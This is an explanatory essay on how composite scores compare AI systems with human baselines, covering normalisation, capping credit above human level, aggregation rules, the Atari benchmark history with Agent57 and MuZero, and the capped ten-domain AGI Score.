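# How to score AI progress when systems exceed human performance on some tasks

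## Measuring a system against human performance

Researchers often measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving a system and a group of people the same tasks and comparing the results. The tasks include video games, school examinations, programming jobs, and visual puzzles. A result on one task is weak evidence of the overall ability of a system that people use for thousands, so researchers usually combine results from several tasks or domains into one number, called a composite score. Composite scores appear on leaderboards, in forecasts, and in arguments about whether a system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with abilities as broad as people's.

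The arithmetic of scoring a system against people causes little dispute as long as people do better on every task. It becomes contentious when a system is far ahead on some tasks and behind on others, as current systems are. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey, records that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks read 50.1% correctly, compared with 90.1% for people.

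Newer systems still show the same contrast. Some have contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, but models still trail people on some visual puzzles. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested them on interactive puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. Humans solved 94.1% of the puzzles, in 33 seconds on average. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1% overall and only 52.0% in the category that combines space and time. The measured size of such a weakness depends partly on how strict the scoring is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions that people find easy. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and closely related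 versions of a question.

A system has an uneven profile, which many authors call "jagged", when its abilities are far above human level in some areas and below it in others. People are also better at some things than others, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the typical human pattern.

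Human performance can also fall in the middle of the systems' scores. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Across 16 tasks, the human annotators ranked below three of the models and above the other ten. A composite score for such systems has to assign values to both results above human level and shortfalls below it, and the test results alone do not determine either value.

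### Normalising, capping and combining

Raw results come in units that nobody can add together, such as game points and percentages of correct answers. The usual remedy is to rescale each one:

x = (result − floor) / (human − floor)

The floor is a result that takes little or no ability, such as random play. "Human" is the human result chosen as the baseline, which may come from a median test-taker, an expert or a record holder, and the choice matters a good deal. The normalised score, x, is 0 at the floor and 1 at the human baseline. A score of 2 means the system got twice as far above the floor as the human did.

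Subtracting the floor matters most when random guessing scores well. Suppose people get 90% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and a model gets 57.5%. Dividing the model's score by the human score gives 0.64, but random guessing would get 25%, so the model is exactly halfway from chance to human performance. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), a paper on training agents for many tasks at once, gives a similar example from simulated robotics. It lists random scores of 2 points for a running task and 273 for a crawling task, with a success score of 700 for both. A robot that scores 350 is about halfway from random to success at running, but less than a fifth of the way at crawling.

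Stanford HAI instead expresses the best model's result each year as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. Morris and colleagues use standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores on a task vary. In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. The first formula, with floors of zero, would give 2.12 and 0.64 for the same results. Both scales place the model above people at mathematics and below them at the puzzles, but only standard deviations account for how much people vary.

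After normalising the scores, researchers decide how much credit to give for performance above human level. A cap gives no further credit above a set level, usually the human baseline. If x is the normalised score, the uncapped score is x and the capped score is min(x, 1), the smaller of x and 1. Many researchers also stop the score from falling below zero, and *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) writes the capped score for Atari video games this way, as max{min{x, 1}, 0}.

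*MELD* (2026), which compares AI systems for automated research, applies the rule to 12 tasks. The floor is the starting solution supplied with each task, and 1 represents the best human reference. All five systems beat the human reference on the Titanic task, so they all receive exactly 1.00, regardless of how far they exceeded it. On the House Prices task, they score between 0.40 and 0.57, so the scores still distinguish the systems.

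A cap on scores can be set above human level. Morris and colleagues suggest cutting off scores at three standard deviations, or at the 99th percentile of human performance, so that extreme results do not outweigh the rest. *JANUS* (2026), another paper on automated research, scores metrics that have a theoretical maximum on a scale where the task's reference result gets 0.5 and only the maximum gets 1. A system can therefore keep gaining credit after it passes the reference, though the room for further gains shrinks as it approaches the maximum.

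What remains is to combine the scores. Four rules cover most of what follows:

- The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number.
- The median is the middle score when they stand in order, or the average of the two middle ones.
- The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores, so a score near zero pulls the whole result down.
- The minimum is the lowest score, whatever the others are.

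Combining results also requires deciding how much each one counts, and that choice alone can change how systems rank. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested models on tasks for robots. When every task counted equally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Google's Gemini 4 at manipulating objects by 47.8% to 44.0%. Gemini 4 led by 47.4% to 44.5% when the same results were averaged with equal weight for each of the thirteen collections that supplied the tasks.

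### A worked example

Suppose two systems are scored on four tasks, with 0 as the floor and 1 as human performance. System A scores 4.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and System B scores 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. A is four times as far above the floor as people on its best task, but close to the floor on its worst. B matches people on two tasks and falls somewhat short on the other two.

| Rule | System A | System B | Leader |
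|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, uncapped | 1.55 | 0.875 | A |
| Median, uncapped | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
| Geometric mean, uncapped | 0.88 | 0.87 | A, barely |
| Arithmetic mean, capped | 0.675 | 0.875 | B |
| Median, capped | 0.75 | 0.90 | B |
| Geometric mean, capped | 0.56 | 0.87 | B |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 | B |

Capping reverses the ranking of A and B with no change in the data. It lowers A's total from 6.2 to 2.7 but leaves B's scores unchanged, because none of them is above 1. The geometric mean nearly closes the gap even without a cap, because A's score of 0.2 divides its product by five, which more than cancels the fourfold increase from its score of 4.0.

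If A's best result doubles from 4.0 to 8.0, its uncapped mean rises by 1.0, to 2.55, and its capped mean does not change. If its worst result doubles instead, from 0.2 to 0.4, both means rise by 0.05. An engineer trying to raise the uncapped mean would therefore gain twenty times as much from doubling the best result as from doubling the worst, while one trying to raise the capped mean would gain nothing from doubling the best. The uncapped geometric mean rises from 0.88 to 1.05 in both cases, because either improvement doubles the product of the results.

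The cap has to apply to each task's score before averaging. Capping A's mean of 1.55 instead would give A a score of 1, even though A falls short on two tasks.

Reversals of this kind happen with real systems. Agent57 and MuZero are two programs that learned to play Atari games. According to *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, Agent57 had the best capped score over 57 games but scored lower than MuZero on the uncapped mean and median. The two Gemini 2.5 Pro results above are a smaller example from a single system. Their uncapped mean is 1.38, well above human level, but their capped mean is 0.82, below it.

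### Distance to a standard and amount of capability

Much of the disagreement over these rules comes from using one number to measure both how far a system is from matching people on every task and how much the system can do.

A capped mean measures how far a system falls short of a standard. A's shortfalls on the four tasks are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.325, or 1 minus its capped mean of 0.675. *MELD* calls this quantity the "optimality gap". B's average shortfall is 0.125, so B is closer to the standard. Improving on a task where A already exceeds people would not bring A any closer, so a measure of distance should ignore it. The uncapped mean does not work as a measure of distance, because A's uncapped mean of 1.55 would give it a shortfall of minus 0.55 even though it trails people on half the tasks.

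The capped mean does not measure how much capability a system has above the cap. If A's best task is finding flaws in software, a doubling of its result there might matter greatly to anyone who uses A or has to defend against it, but the capped mean would not change. Someone who tracked only that number could conclude that progress had stopped.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose an AGI Score in *A Definition of AGI*. It runs from 0% to 100% over ten cognitive domains, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult. They write that current AIs are narrower than such people overall "but far smarter on some specific tasks". They also warn that the score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. AI systems with low scores could therefore still have large effects on the world, and those effects could jump without any change in the score.

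An uncapped mean is only a rough measure of how far a system exceeds human performance. A normalised score of 4.0 on a game means the system scored four times as many points above the floor as the human baseline. Depending on the game, that might take four times the skill, or only slightly more skill and a lot of patience. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does on a particular test, from capability, which is the underlying ability that explains the result. Inferring capability requires knowing how hard the test items are. For mazes, the measure of capability could be the size of the largest maze that a system reliably solves. Adding a hundred tiny mazes to the test should not change that figure, but it would raise the percentage solved. Burden also asks what to make of a chess program that could beat a world champion yet lose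 to an amateur. Its average win rate would be a poor guide to the result of its next game.

The same confusion affects disputes over AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares three prominent ways of measuring AGI, based on levels of performance, human psychological tests, and how efficiently a system learns new skills, and concludes that they measure three different quantities. Aguilera Briones also points out that "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. People who agree on every test result can therefore still disagree about how close a system is to AGI.

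### Four ways to treat uneven results

One approach is to cap the credit. Hendrycks and colleagues treat human level as the full mark, so a surplus in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. A second approach counts the excess, as Stanford HAI does when it reports values above 100%. A third penalises weak areas, so that a low result lowers the overall score more than an equally high result raises it. *JANUS* does this by taking a geometric mean over the different settings of each task, and because it clips the scores first, it combines a penalty with a cap. A fourth approach reports each area separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting, for each of ten mental faculties, the percentage of a sample of adults that the system outperforms.

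## The case for capping credit, as made in the Atari games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards such as points in a game. Researchers in this field had to choose early on between capped and uncapped scores. By 2020 their best agents scored dozens of times the human result in some Atari games and close to nothing in others.

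Researchers tested agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013 to measure general competence. One agent had to learn many games with as little game-specific help as possible. Most of the comparisons below use the same 57 games.

DeepMind's DQN, from 2015, was the first agent to reach human-level scores on many Atari games. Its developers' figures for random play and for a human tester became the usual reference points. The human-normalised score sets random play at 0 and the human baseline at 1. In Breakout, random play averages 1.7 points and the human baseline is 30.5. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* lists a score of 417.5 for a later agent called Rainbow, so Rainbow's human-normalised score is (417.5 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 14.4. Atari papers usually write this as a percentage, here 1,444%.

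### How a few games dominate the mean

Once a human-normalised score exceeds 1, its size depends heavily on how the game awards points. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) gives the possible scores as −21 to 21 in Pong and 0 to 999,900 in Chopper Command. The human tester averaged 14.6 in Pong, so a perfect player gets a normalised score of only 1.18, while a perfect Chopper Command player gets 152.

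An agent that played Chopper Command perfectly and the other 56 games at random would have a mean score of 2.67, so it would appear to perform at 267% of human level although it could play only one game. If each game's score were capped at human level, its mean would be 0.018.

Real results show a milder form of the problem. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, compared eight agents on 55 games, and two of the agents had normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. A score of 50 on one game out of 55 adds 0.91 to the mean, nearly enough to bring the average to human level without any contribution from the other 54.

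### What the median leaves out

Many researchers switched to the median, which does not change however high an agent's best scores go. Unfortunately, it also doesn't change when the worst scores fall. With 57 games, the median is the 29th-highest score, so an agent could drop to zero on all 28 games below it and keep the same median. Fan adds that researchers can raise the median by tuning an agent for the games near the middle, while its mean score stays poor.

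The median is also unstable when researchers train an agent only a few times. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five agents 100 times on 26 games, then drew smaller sets of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. For an agent called SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the median of all 100 by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a rival. They estimated that reliable medians would take 50 to 100 runs, but most published results on these games came from three or five.

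### Agent57, MuZero and R2D2

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) argued for a cap in *Agent57*, pointing out that the leading agents had excellent average scores but failed almost completely on a handful of games. MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, beat the human baseline on 51 of the 57 games. R2D2, which learns from a large store of past play, beat it on 52.

The remaining games are hard for particular reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end and depends on the time taken, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. The agent has to connect a poor result with a mistake it made much earlier.

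Badia and colleagues wanted a measure of general performance that emphasised such games. They reported the capped mean alongside the older measures:

| Measure | Agent57 | MuZero | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% | 4,622% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% | 1,936% |
| Capped mean | 100.0% | 89.9% | 94.3% |
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 | 52 |
| 20th percentile of games | 325% | 171% | 215% |
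| 5th percentile of games | 117% | 0.03% | 50% |

MuZero has the highest mean score, followed by Agent57 and then R2D2. MuZero also has the highest median, but there R2D2 is very slightly ahead of Agent57. Ranking the agents by capped mean reverses the median order, putting Agent57 first and MuZero last.

The capped mean also shows how badly MuZero did on its weak games. A capped mean of 89.92% over 57 games is a total of 51.25. The 51 games above human level contribute 1 each, leaving 0.25 for the other six. On those six, MuZero averaged about 4% of the way from random play to the human baseline. The same calculation for R2D2 gives about 35% on the five games where it fell below human level.

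If MuZero's developers had brought all six games up to human level, the capped mean would have risen by about 10 percentage points, from 90% to 100%. The uncapped mean would also have risen by about 10 points, from 5,662% to 5,672%, but the gain would have been hard to notice next to the large scores from other games, which partly reflect how many points those games award. This is a good reason to cap when the aim is to measure general competence.

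The choice of measure also affects which problems seem worth working on. Agent57 trains a family of 32 strategies, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and a controller learns which to favour in each game and at each stage of training. In Skiing, the controller quickly settled on a strategy that gives great weight to distant rewards. When the researchers gave distant rewards the same weight in R2D2 for every game, R2D2 passed the human baseline in Skiing but became very unstable across the full set of games. Someone trying to raise the uncapped mean would have had little reason to look for a way to do well in Skiing without this instability.

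The comparison is not entirely even. Badia and colleagues took MuZero's results from its developers, but for the agents they ran themselves, they reported the best average reached during training. Agarwal and colleagues later warned that taking a maximum this way biases scores upwards. Agent57 also needed a lot of practice, passing the human baseline on 51 games within five billion video frames but taking 78 billion to pass it on Skiing, the last game. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* puts Agent57's full training at 100 billion frames, about 53 years of continuous play, compared with 20 billion for MuZero.

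Some of the figures also vary between papers. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* reports a mean of 4,995% and a median of 2,041% for MuZero, both still higher than Agent57's. It reports a median of only 1,342% for R2D2, taken from the original R2D2 paper, which would put R2D2 well behind Agent57. The contrast between Agent57 and MuZero is therefore more reliable than R2D2's exact rank.

### How good is an agent above the cap?

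*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* objects that a capped score of 100% shows only that an agent has passed the human baseline, not how good the agent is. This becomes a serious problem once more than one agent reaches the maximum.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists scores for Agent57 after 90 billion frames and for a newer agent, MEME, after 200 million. Both agents beat the human baseline on all of the first twelve games in alphabetical order, so both have a capped mean of exactly 1 on those games. Yet Agent57 scored about six times as many points as MEME in Alien, and MEME scored about twice as many as Agent57 in Asteroids.

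The capped score remains useful for measuring how quickly agents learn. After one billion frames, Agent57 had passed the human baseline on three of those twelve games, while MEME had passed it on all twelve after a fifth as many frames. So the capped score can distinguish the two agents early in training, even though it cannot distinguish their later results.

Badia and colleagues wrote that a full capped score "by no means marks the end of Atari research", and that MuZero's results showed how much higher Agent57's average could go. They also published the score for every game, so readers can apply a different scoring rule.

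### Weak baselines and world records

How demanding a cap at human level is depends on the human result used to set it. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argued that the usual baseline was far below what good players can do. They collected world records for 58 games and put them on the usual scale, where 100% is the baseline score. The records had a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%, compared with roughly 200% and 800% for Rainbow, a leading agent at the time.

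"Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?" proposes a record-normalised score, which replaces the usual human baseline with the world record, so that 100% means matching the record. Rainbow's published median score was about twice the human baseline, but is 4.2% on this scale. The paper's improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median of 3.1% under stricter test conditions and beat the record on four games.

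Agarwal and colleagues kept record-normalised scores out of their main results because comparing agents with human record holders can be unfair. Researchers usually stop an Atari agent after 30 minutes of play, while record holders may have played for many hours. In games where a good player never dies, the score depends mostly on the time allowed.

Toromanoff and colleagues tested how much the time limit matters by almost removing it, allowing up to 100 hours. Rainbow-IQN's median rose from 2.8% to 3.1%, and it beat the record on four games instead of one. Extra time helps on some games, but it explains very little of the gap on a typical one. They trained the agent only once on most games, so small differences deserve some caution.

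Agent57's capped score of 100% meant that it beat one set of human results in every game. *Atari-5* (2022) labels those results "average human", while Toromanoff and colleagues describe them as a beginner's. Agent57 did less well against world records. According to *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, it beat the record on 18 of 57 games, and its median score was 44% of the way from random play to the record.

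This is a strong objection to placing the cap at the usual baseline but a weaker one to having a cap, because the mean can mislead on the record scale as well. GDI-H³, the agent that *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* introduces, beat the record on 22 of the 57 games and had a median of 51%, but its mean was 154%, which makes it sound much better than the best human players.

Toromanoff and colleagues accordingly kept a cap for games that can continue indefinitely, at 200% of the record. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* applies that limit to every game and reports the mean with and without it:

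| Agent | Record-normalised mean | Same mean, capped at 200% |
|---|---|---|
| GDI-H³ | 154.3% | 71.3% |
| MuZero | 152.1% | 71.9% |
| Agent57 | 125.9% | 76.3% |

The cap reverses the order again, even with a much harder baseline and credit allowed up to twice the record. The disagreement between capped and uncapped rankings evidently did not come only from using a weak human tester. The choice of baseline can also change the order. MuZero's median is far above GDI-H³'s on the usual human scale (2,041% to 1,146%) but slightly below it on the record scale (49.8% to 50.6%).

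### The interquartile mean and the optimality gap

Agarwal and colleagues recommended two replacements for the usual mean and median. One, the interquartile mean, pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest 25%, and averages the rest. It limits the influence of extreme scores but uses far more of the data than the median does, so it is steadier when there are few runs. For SPR, the expected interquartile mean from three runs differed from that of 100 runs by 0.006, while the expected median differed by 0.05.

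An invented example shows how it treats failures. An agent plays eight games once each and gets normalised scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 2, 5 and 60. Then its weakest games fall to zero:

| Case | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 8.98 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.95 |
| Two weakest games fall to 0 | 8.76 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| Three weakest games fall to 0 | 8.65 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.63 |

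The third failure changes the interquartile mean but not the median. The first two don't affect the interquartile mean because they fall in the bottom quarter of scores, which it discards. With one result per game, it would also leave out all six of MuZero's failures, which are about a tenth of the 57 games. The interquartile mean measures typical performance well, but it can't replace a cap for someone looking for complete failures.

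The other replacement, the optimality gap, does register them. It is the average shortfall from the earlier four-task example, but with a threshold, γ, that researchers can choose:

optimality gap = average of max(γ − x, 0)

Agarwal and colleagues set γ to 1, the human baseline. The shortfall for a score x is then 1 − min(x, 1), so the gap is one minus the capped mean. MuZero's capped mean of 89.9% gives a gap of 10.1%. The gap is 5.7% for R2D2 and zero for Agent57.

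Published figures can differ slightly from this for two reasons. First, Badia and colleagues also raise negative scores to zero, whereas the gap counts the full shortfall of an agent that plays worse than random. Second, the result depends on whether scores are capped before or after averaging. If two training runs on a game score 0 and 2, averaging them first gives 1, which leaves no gap. Capping each run first gives 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues cap individual runs, so an agent that succeeds only some of the time does worse on their measure.

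A graph of the share of runs that score above each threshold, starting from zero, shows how the capped mean relates to the ordinary mean. If no score is negative, the whole area under the curve is the ordinary mean. Capping scores at human level, which is 1, removes the area to the right of 1, and the area that remains under the curve is the capped mean. The area above the curve between 0 and 1 is the optimality gap.

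When Agarwal and colleagues applied these measures to the eight agents on 55 games, the ranking depended on the measure. Recent agents had generally improved on the median and interquartile mean, but seemed to do worse on games where they scored below human level. This supports a cap with evidence beyond the Agent57 comparison, because it suggests that average performance can improve while scores on the weak games fall.

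The position of the cap matters because it can change which agent seems better. In the same results, an agent called IQN seemed better than Rainbow at thresholds of 2 and above but worse at lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a threshold of 1 makes sense only if improvement beyond human level is not very important. When no particular threshold is preferable, they suggest plotting the gap over a range of thresholds.

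### The benchmark by 2025 and 2026

Later papers kept using the Atari games, but often with fewer games or much less training. *Atari-5* reduced the benchmark to five games, and also estimates the 57-game median from only three or ten. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) reports the share of the 57 games on which an agent exceeds each normalised score, so readers can see how often the agent beats the human baseline and how often it does so by a wide margin.

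That estimate uses logarithms to shrink large scores. If Z is the normalised score as a percentage, with negative values set to zero, each game contributes log₁₀(1 + Z) before weighting. Human-level performance contributes 2.0, and a score a hundred times as high contributes 4.0. Improvement beyond human level always increases a game's contribution, but only a very large improvement increases it much. The result is still an estimate of a median, so it is a poor guide to an agent's performance on its worst games.

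The human baseline has stayed in use longer than most of the agents. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) normalises results on 26 games with the random and human scores that DQN's developers published in 2015, and calls the human scores "professional". The games are from Atari 100k, a version of the benchmark that limits an agent to two to three hours of play per game. Human level is much harder to reach under that limit, so a capped score can again separate agents that would all reach the cap with enough practice.

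## The AGI Score, which stops at human level

Hendrycks and colleagues cap a system's score in each area of human mental ability, much as the Atari researchers capped scores game by game. Their AGI Score, published in October 2025, gives a system up to ten points in each of ten domains and adds them up. A system that matched a well-educated adult in every domain would score 100%, and so would one that was far better in every domain.

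The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory of how people's mental abilities differ. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others and, to a lesser degree, on very different tests. Psychologists used correlations like these to group many narrow skills into a few broad abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed. Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition, though some psychologists criticize it. The team adapted it for machines and graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from March 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025.

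| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
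| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas and facts fluently, without making facts up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

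Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from images and sound, where GPT-4 scored nothing. Neither model scored anything for long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that such models stop learning once their training ends and start each session with no memory of the last. Khoja also co-authored the AGI Score.

### How a system earns points

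In mathematics, each of five areas is worth two points, one for basic ability and one for proficiency.

| Area | First point | Second point | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Sums with numbers of up to five digits | Simple word problems | 2 | 2 |
| Algebra | Problems at the level of the SAT, a US college entrance test | School competition problems | 1 | 2 |
| Geometry | SAT-level problems | School competition problems | 0 | 2 |
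| Probability | SAT-level problems | Undergraduate problems | 1 | 2 |
| Calculus | A first course | A second course, including functions of several variables | 0 | 2 |

A system gets both arithmetic points if it correctly answers more than 95% of the questions in GSM8K, a public collection of word problems. Graders also have to check that it hasn't memorised the answers and still gets the questions right when they are changed slightly. In algebra the pass mark is 90% on part of a harder collection called MATH, and in geometry it is 95%. For probability and calculus, Hendrycks and colleagues give sample problems but no pass mark.

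Other domains use different rules. Four of the ten reasoning points depend on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles used in intelligence testing. A system gets no points for scoring below the median person, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th. Graders apply this rule once to puzzles shown as pictures and once to puzzles described in words. In visual perception, a system gets two points for proficiency at one of five tasks and four for all five, so mastering a second, third or fourth task adds no points.

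The standard therefore varies from item to item. For speed, it is the average well-educated adult, and for science, it is the top grade in US Advanced Placement exams, which often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or better among those who take them. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes 100% as the human level, but few people would reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having a degree.

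### What the ten-point maximum leaves out

GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a later model can't beat its total by being better at mathematics. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. If GPT-5 had acquired that ability and no other, its AGI Score would still be 57%.

The appendices to the definition contain little about performance above the standard. They are clearest on science, where a system earns one point for proficiency in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and the full two points for proficiency in two. A third subject adds nothing, because the aim is to test for appreciable knowledge of science, "not knowledge of every subject". Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same limit to social science. A system earns each speed point if it meets or exceeds the human average,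 by any margin.

GPT-5 far exceeds that average in some areas. According to Khoja and Hiscott, it is much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics. Those skills account for all three of its speed points, the same three GPT-4 got. They also write that models know far more than any person, yet GPT-5 has only nine points for general knowledge because it lost one on culture. They accept this consequence of the cap and advise anyone judging how close a system is to AGI to look at where it falls short.

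The score also misses a good deal of progress below human level, because many items have a single pass mark. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of several tests, including SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. On part of SPACE, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with a human average of 88.9%. GPT-5 got neither point. The four points for factual accuracy go only to systems that make up answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30%, and cutting that rate from 30% to 6% would earn nothing.

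The score missed these improvements because it uses pass marks. A capped mean of the underlying test results would have shown them, so the score could be fixed without removing the cap.

### Why the standard is one person

Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure whether a system has the range of abilities that an educated individual has, not the combined skill of all experts, which no individual has. Extra credit for extra skill would work against that aim because it could offset missing abilities. Suppose the mathematics domain had no maximum and a successor to GPT-5 earned 53 points there, with no change anywhere else. Its total would be 100% even though it still couldn't remember anything from the day before.

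"A Definition of AGI" also names systems that meet other standards. A superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones, and "recursive AI" can carry out the whole of AI research and development without human help. The paper also lists AI that could create a pandemic or run sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Some of these systems could arrive before AGI.

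Hendrycks and colleagues also keep economic value separate from their definition of AGI. They object to defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered, because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also make billions.

This is a good defence of the cap for the paper's question, but it won't help someone who wants to track a particular danger such as cyberattacks.

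### Equal weights and the system without a memory

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10% of the score because they want to reward breadth and do not claim to know which abilities matter most in a machine. They describe these weights as one of many reasonable choices.

The choice of weights affects the totals moderately. GPT-5 would score 52% if long-term memory storage counted twice as much as each of the other domains, and 61% if mathematics did. No set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 does at least as well in all ten domains. For two newer models with different strengths, the ranking might well depend on the weights.

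The weights within each domain also matter. Transcribing speech is worth four points, as much as algebra and calculus combined, while remembering the gist of a story two days later is worth one.

Adding up the points causes a more serious problem, which Hendrycks and colleagues point out. A system with full marks in nine domains and nothing for memory storage would score 90%. They compare this to amnesia and say the system would be severely limited despite its high total. A system with nine points in every domain would also score 90%, and would presumably be far more useful as a colleague. The cap stops a system from earning more than ten points for mathematics, but those ten still count as much as the ten it lacks for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all ten domain scores along with the total.

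"A Definition of AGI" also compares the mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, which doesn't fit well with scoring by a simple sum. If the comparison is right, a zero for memory should lower a system's score by much more than ten points, as it would under a geometric mean.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

People who do well on Raven's puzzles usually do well on other mental tests, so a psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a short test. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that abilities may not be correlated in this way in AI systems, and they treat the puzzles only as a test of one kind of reasoning.

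Their own results give the warning some support. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score rose by seven points in reasoning and six in mathematics but did not change in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. They do cite research that found many AI capabilities rise together with the computing power used in training. But that kind of correlation is weak evidence about an ability that every model in the sample lacks.

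A person and a machine can also fail the same test for different reasons. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles when given descriptions in words than when given the pictures. With the descriptions, the models beat most people. They seem to do worse on the picture version because they are poor at seeing, whereas a person who failed it might be poor at reasoning. The AGI Score partly deals with this by splitting the points between the two versions, but two of its ten points for "reasoning" then depend on vision.

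Working memory is another example. GPT-4 got full marks for remembering and rearranging short pieces of text, yet Hendrycks and colleagues blame its poor proofreading partly on imprecise working memory. They note that GPT-5's improvement in handling long texts appears under reading and writing. So the weakness did affect the total, but through the reading and writing score rather than the working memory score.

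Fourteen points, for memory storage and for avoiding invented facts, depend partly on what graders let a system use during a test. In the storage tests, graders start a new session and turn off external tools such as internet search. Many of the tests also call for a delay of 48 hours or a week filled with other experiences. This resembles a human memory test, in which nobody may bring notes, but a program is much harder to separate from its tools than a person is from a notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a built-in component that keeps adjusting the model as it learns, but they regard looking things up in a database as a workaround. They also graded GPT-5 with a mode that lets it write out long reasoning before it answers, which could be considered an aid too.

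I think the score is still meaningful. It works fairly well as a list of things an educated adult can do, and GPT-5 can plainly do many more of them than GPT-4. The objection is much stronger against treating a domain score as a measure of some faculty inside the machine.

### Easy questions and leaked answers

Some of the sample questions illustrate only the lower end of each skill, such as adding 19 and 11 or counting the letter r in "raspberry", so they look too easy for a definition of general intelligence. Most of the pass marks rely on larger tests, but many of those tests are public, which is more worrying. GSM8K and MATH both date from 2021, before either model came out, so their questions may have been in the training data.

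Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the tests. They recommend rephrasing questions or using similar but distinct ones, and they keep two private sets of Raven's puzzles. They also define each ability by a description of the task rather than by a particular benchmark, so graders can switch to a better test when one appears.

It is less clear how much this protected the published scores. According to the general discussion, passing a benchmark is usually necessary but not sufficient. According to several appendix entries, it is sufficient if the system also passes checks for memorisation and robustness. Those checks are therefore very important, but the result tables list only the points awarded. A reader cannot tell from them whether GPT-5 passed an item easily or narrowly, or how well it answered reworded questions.

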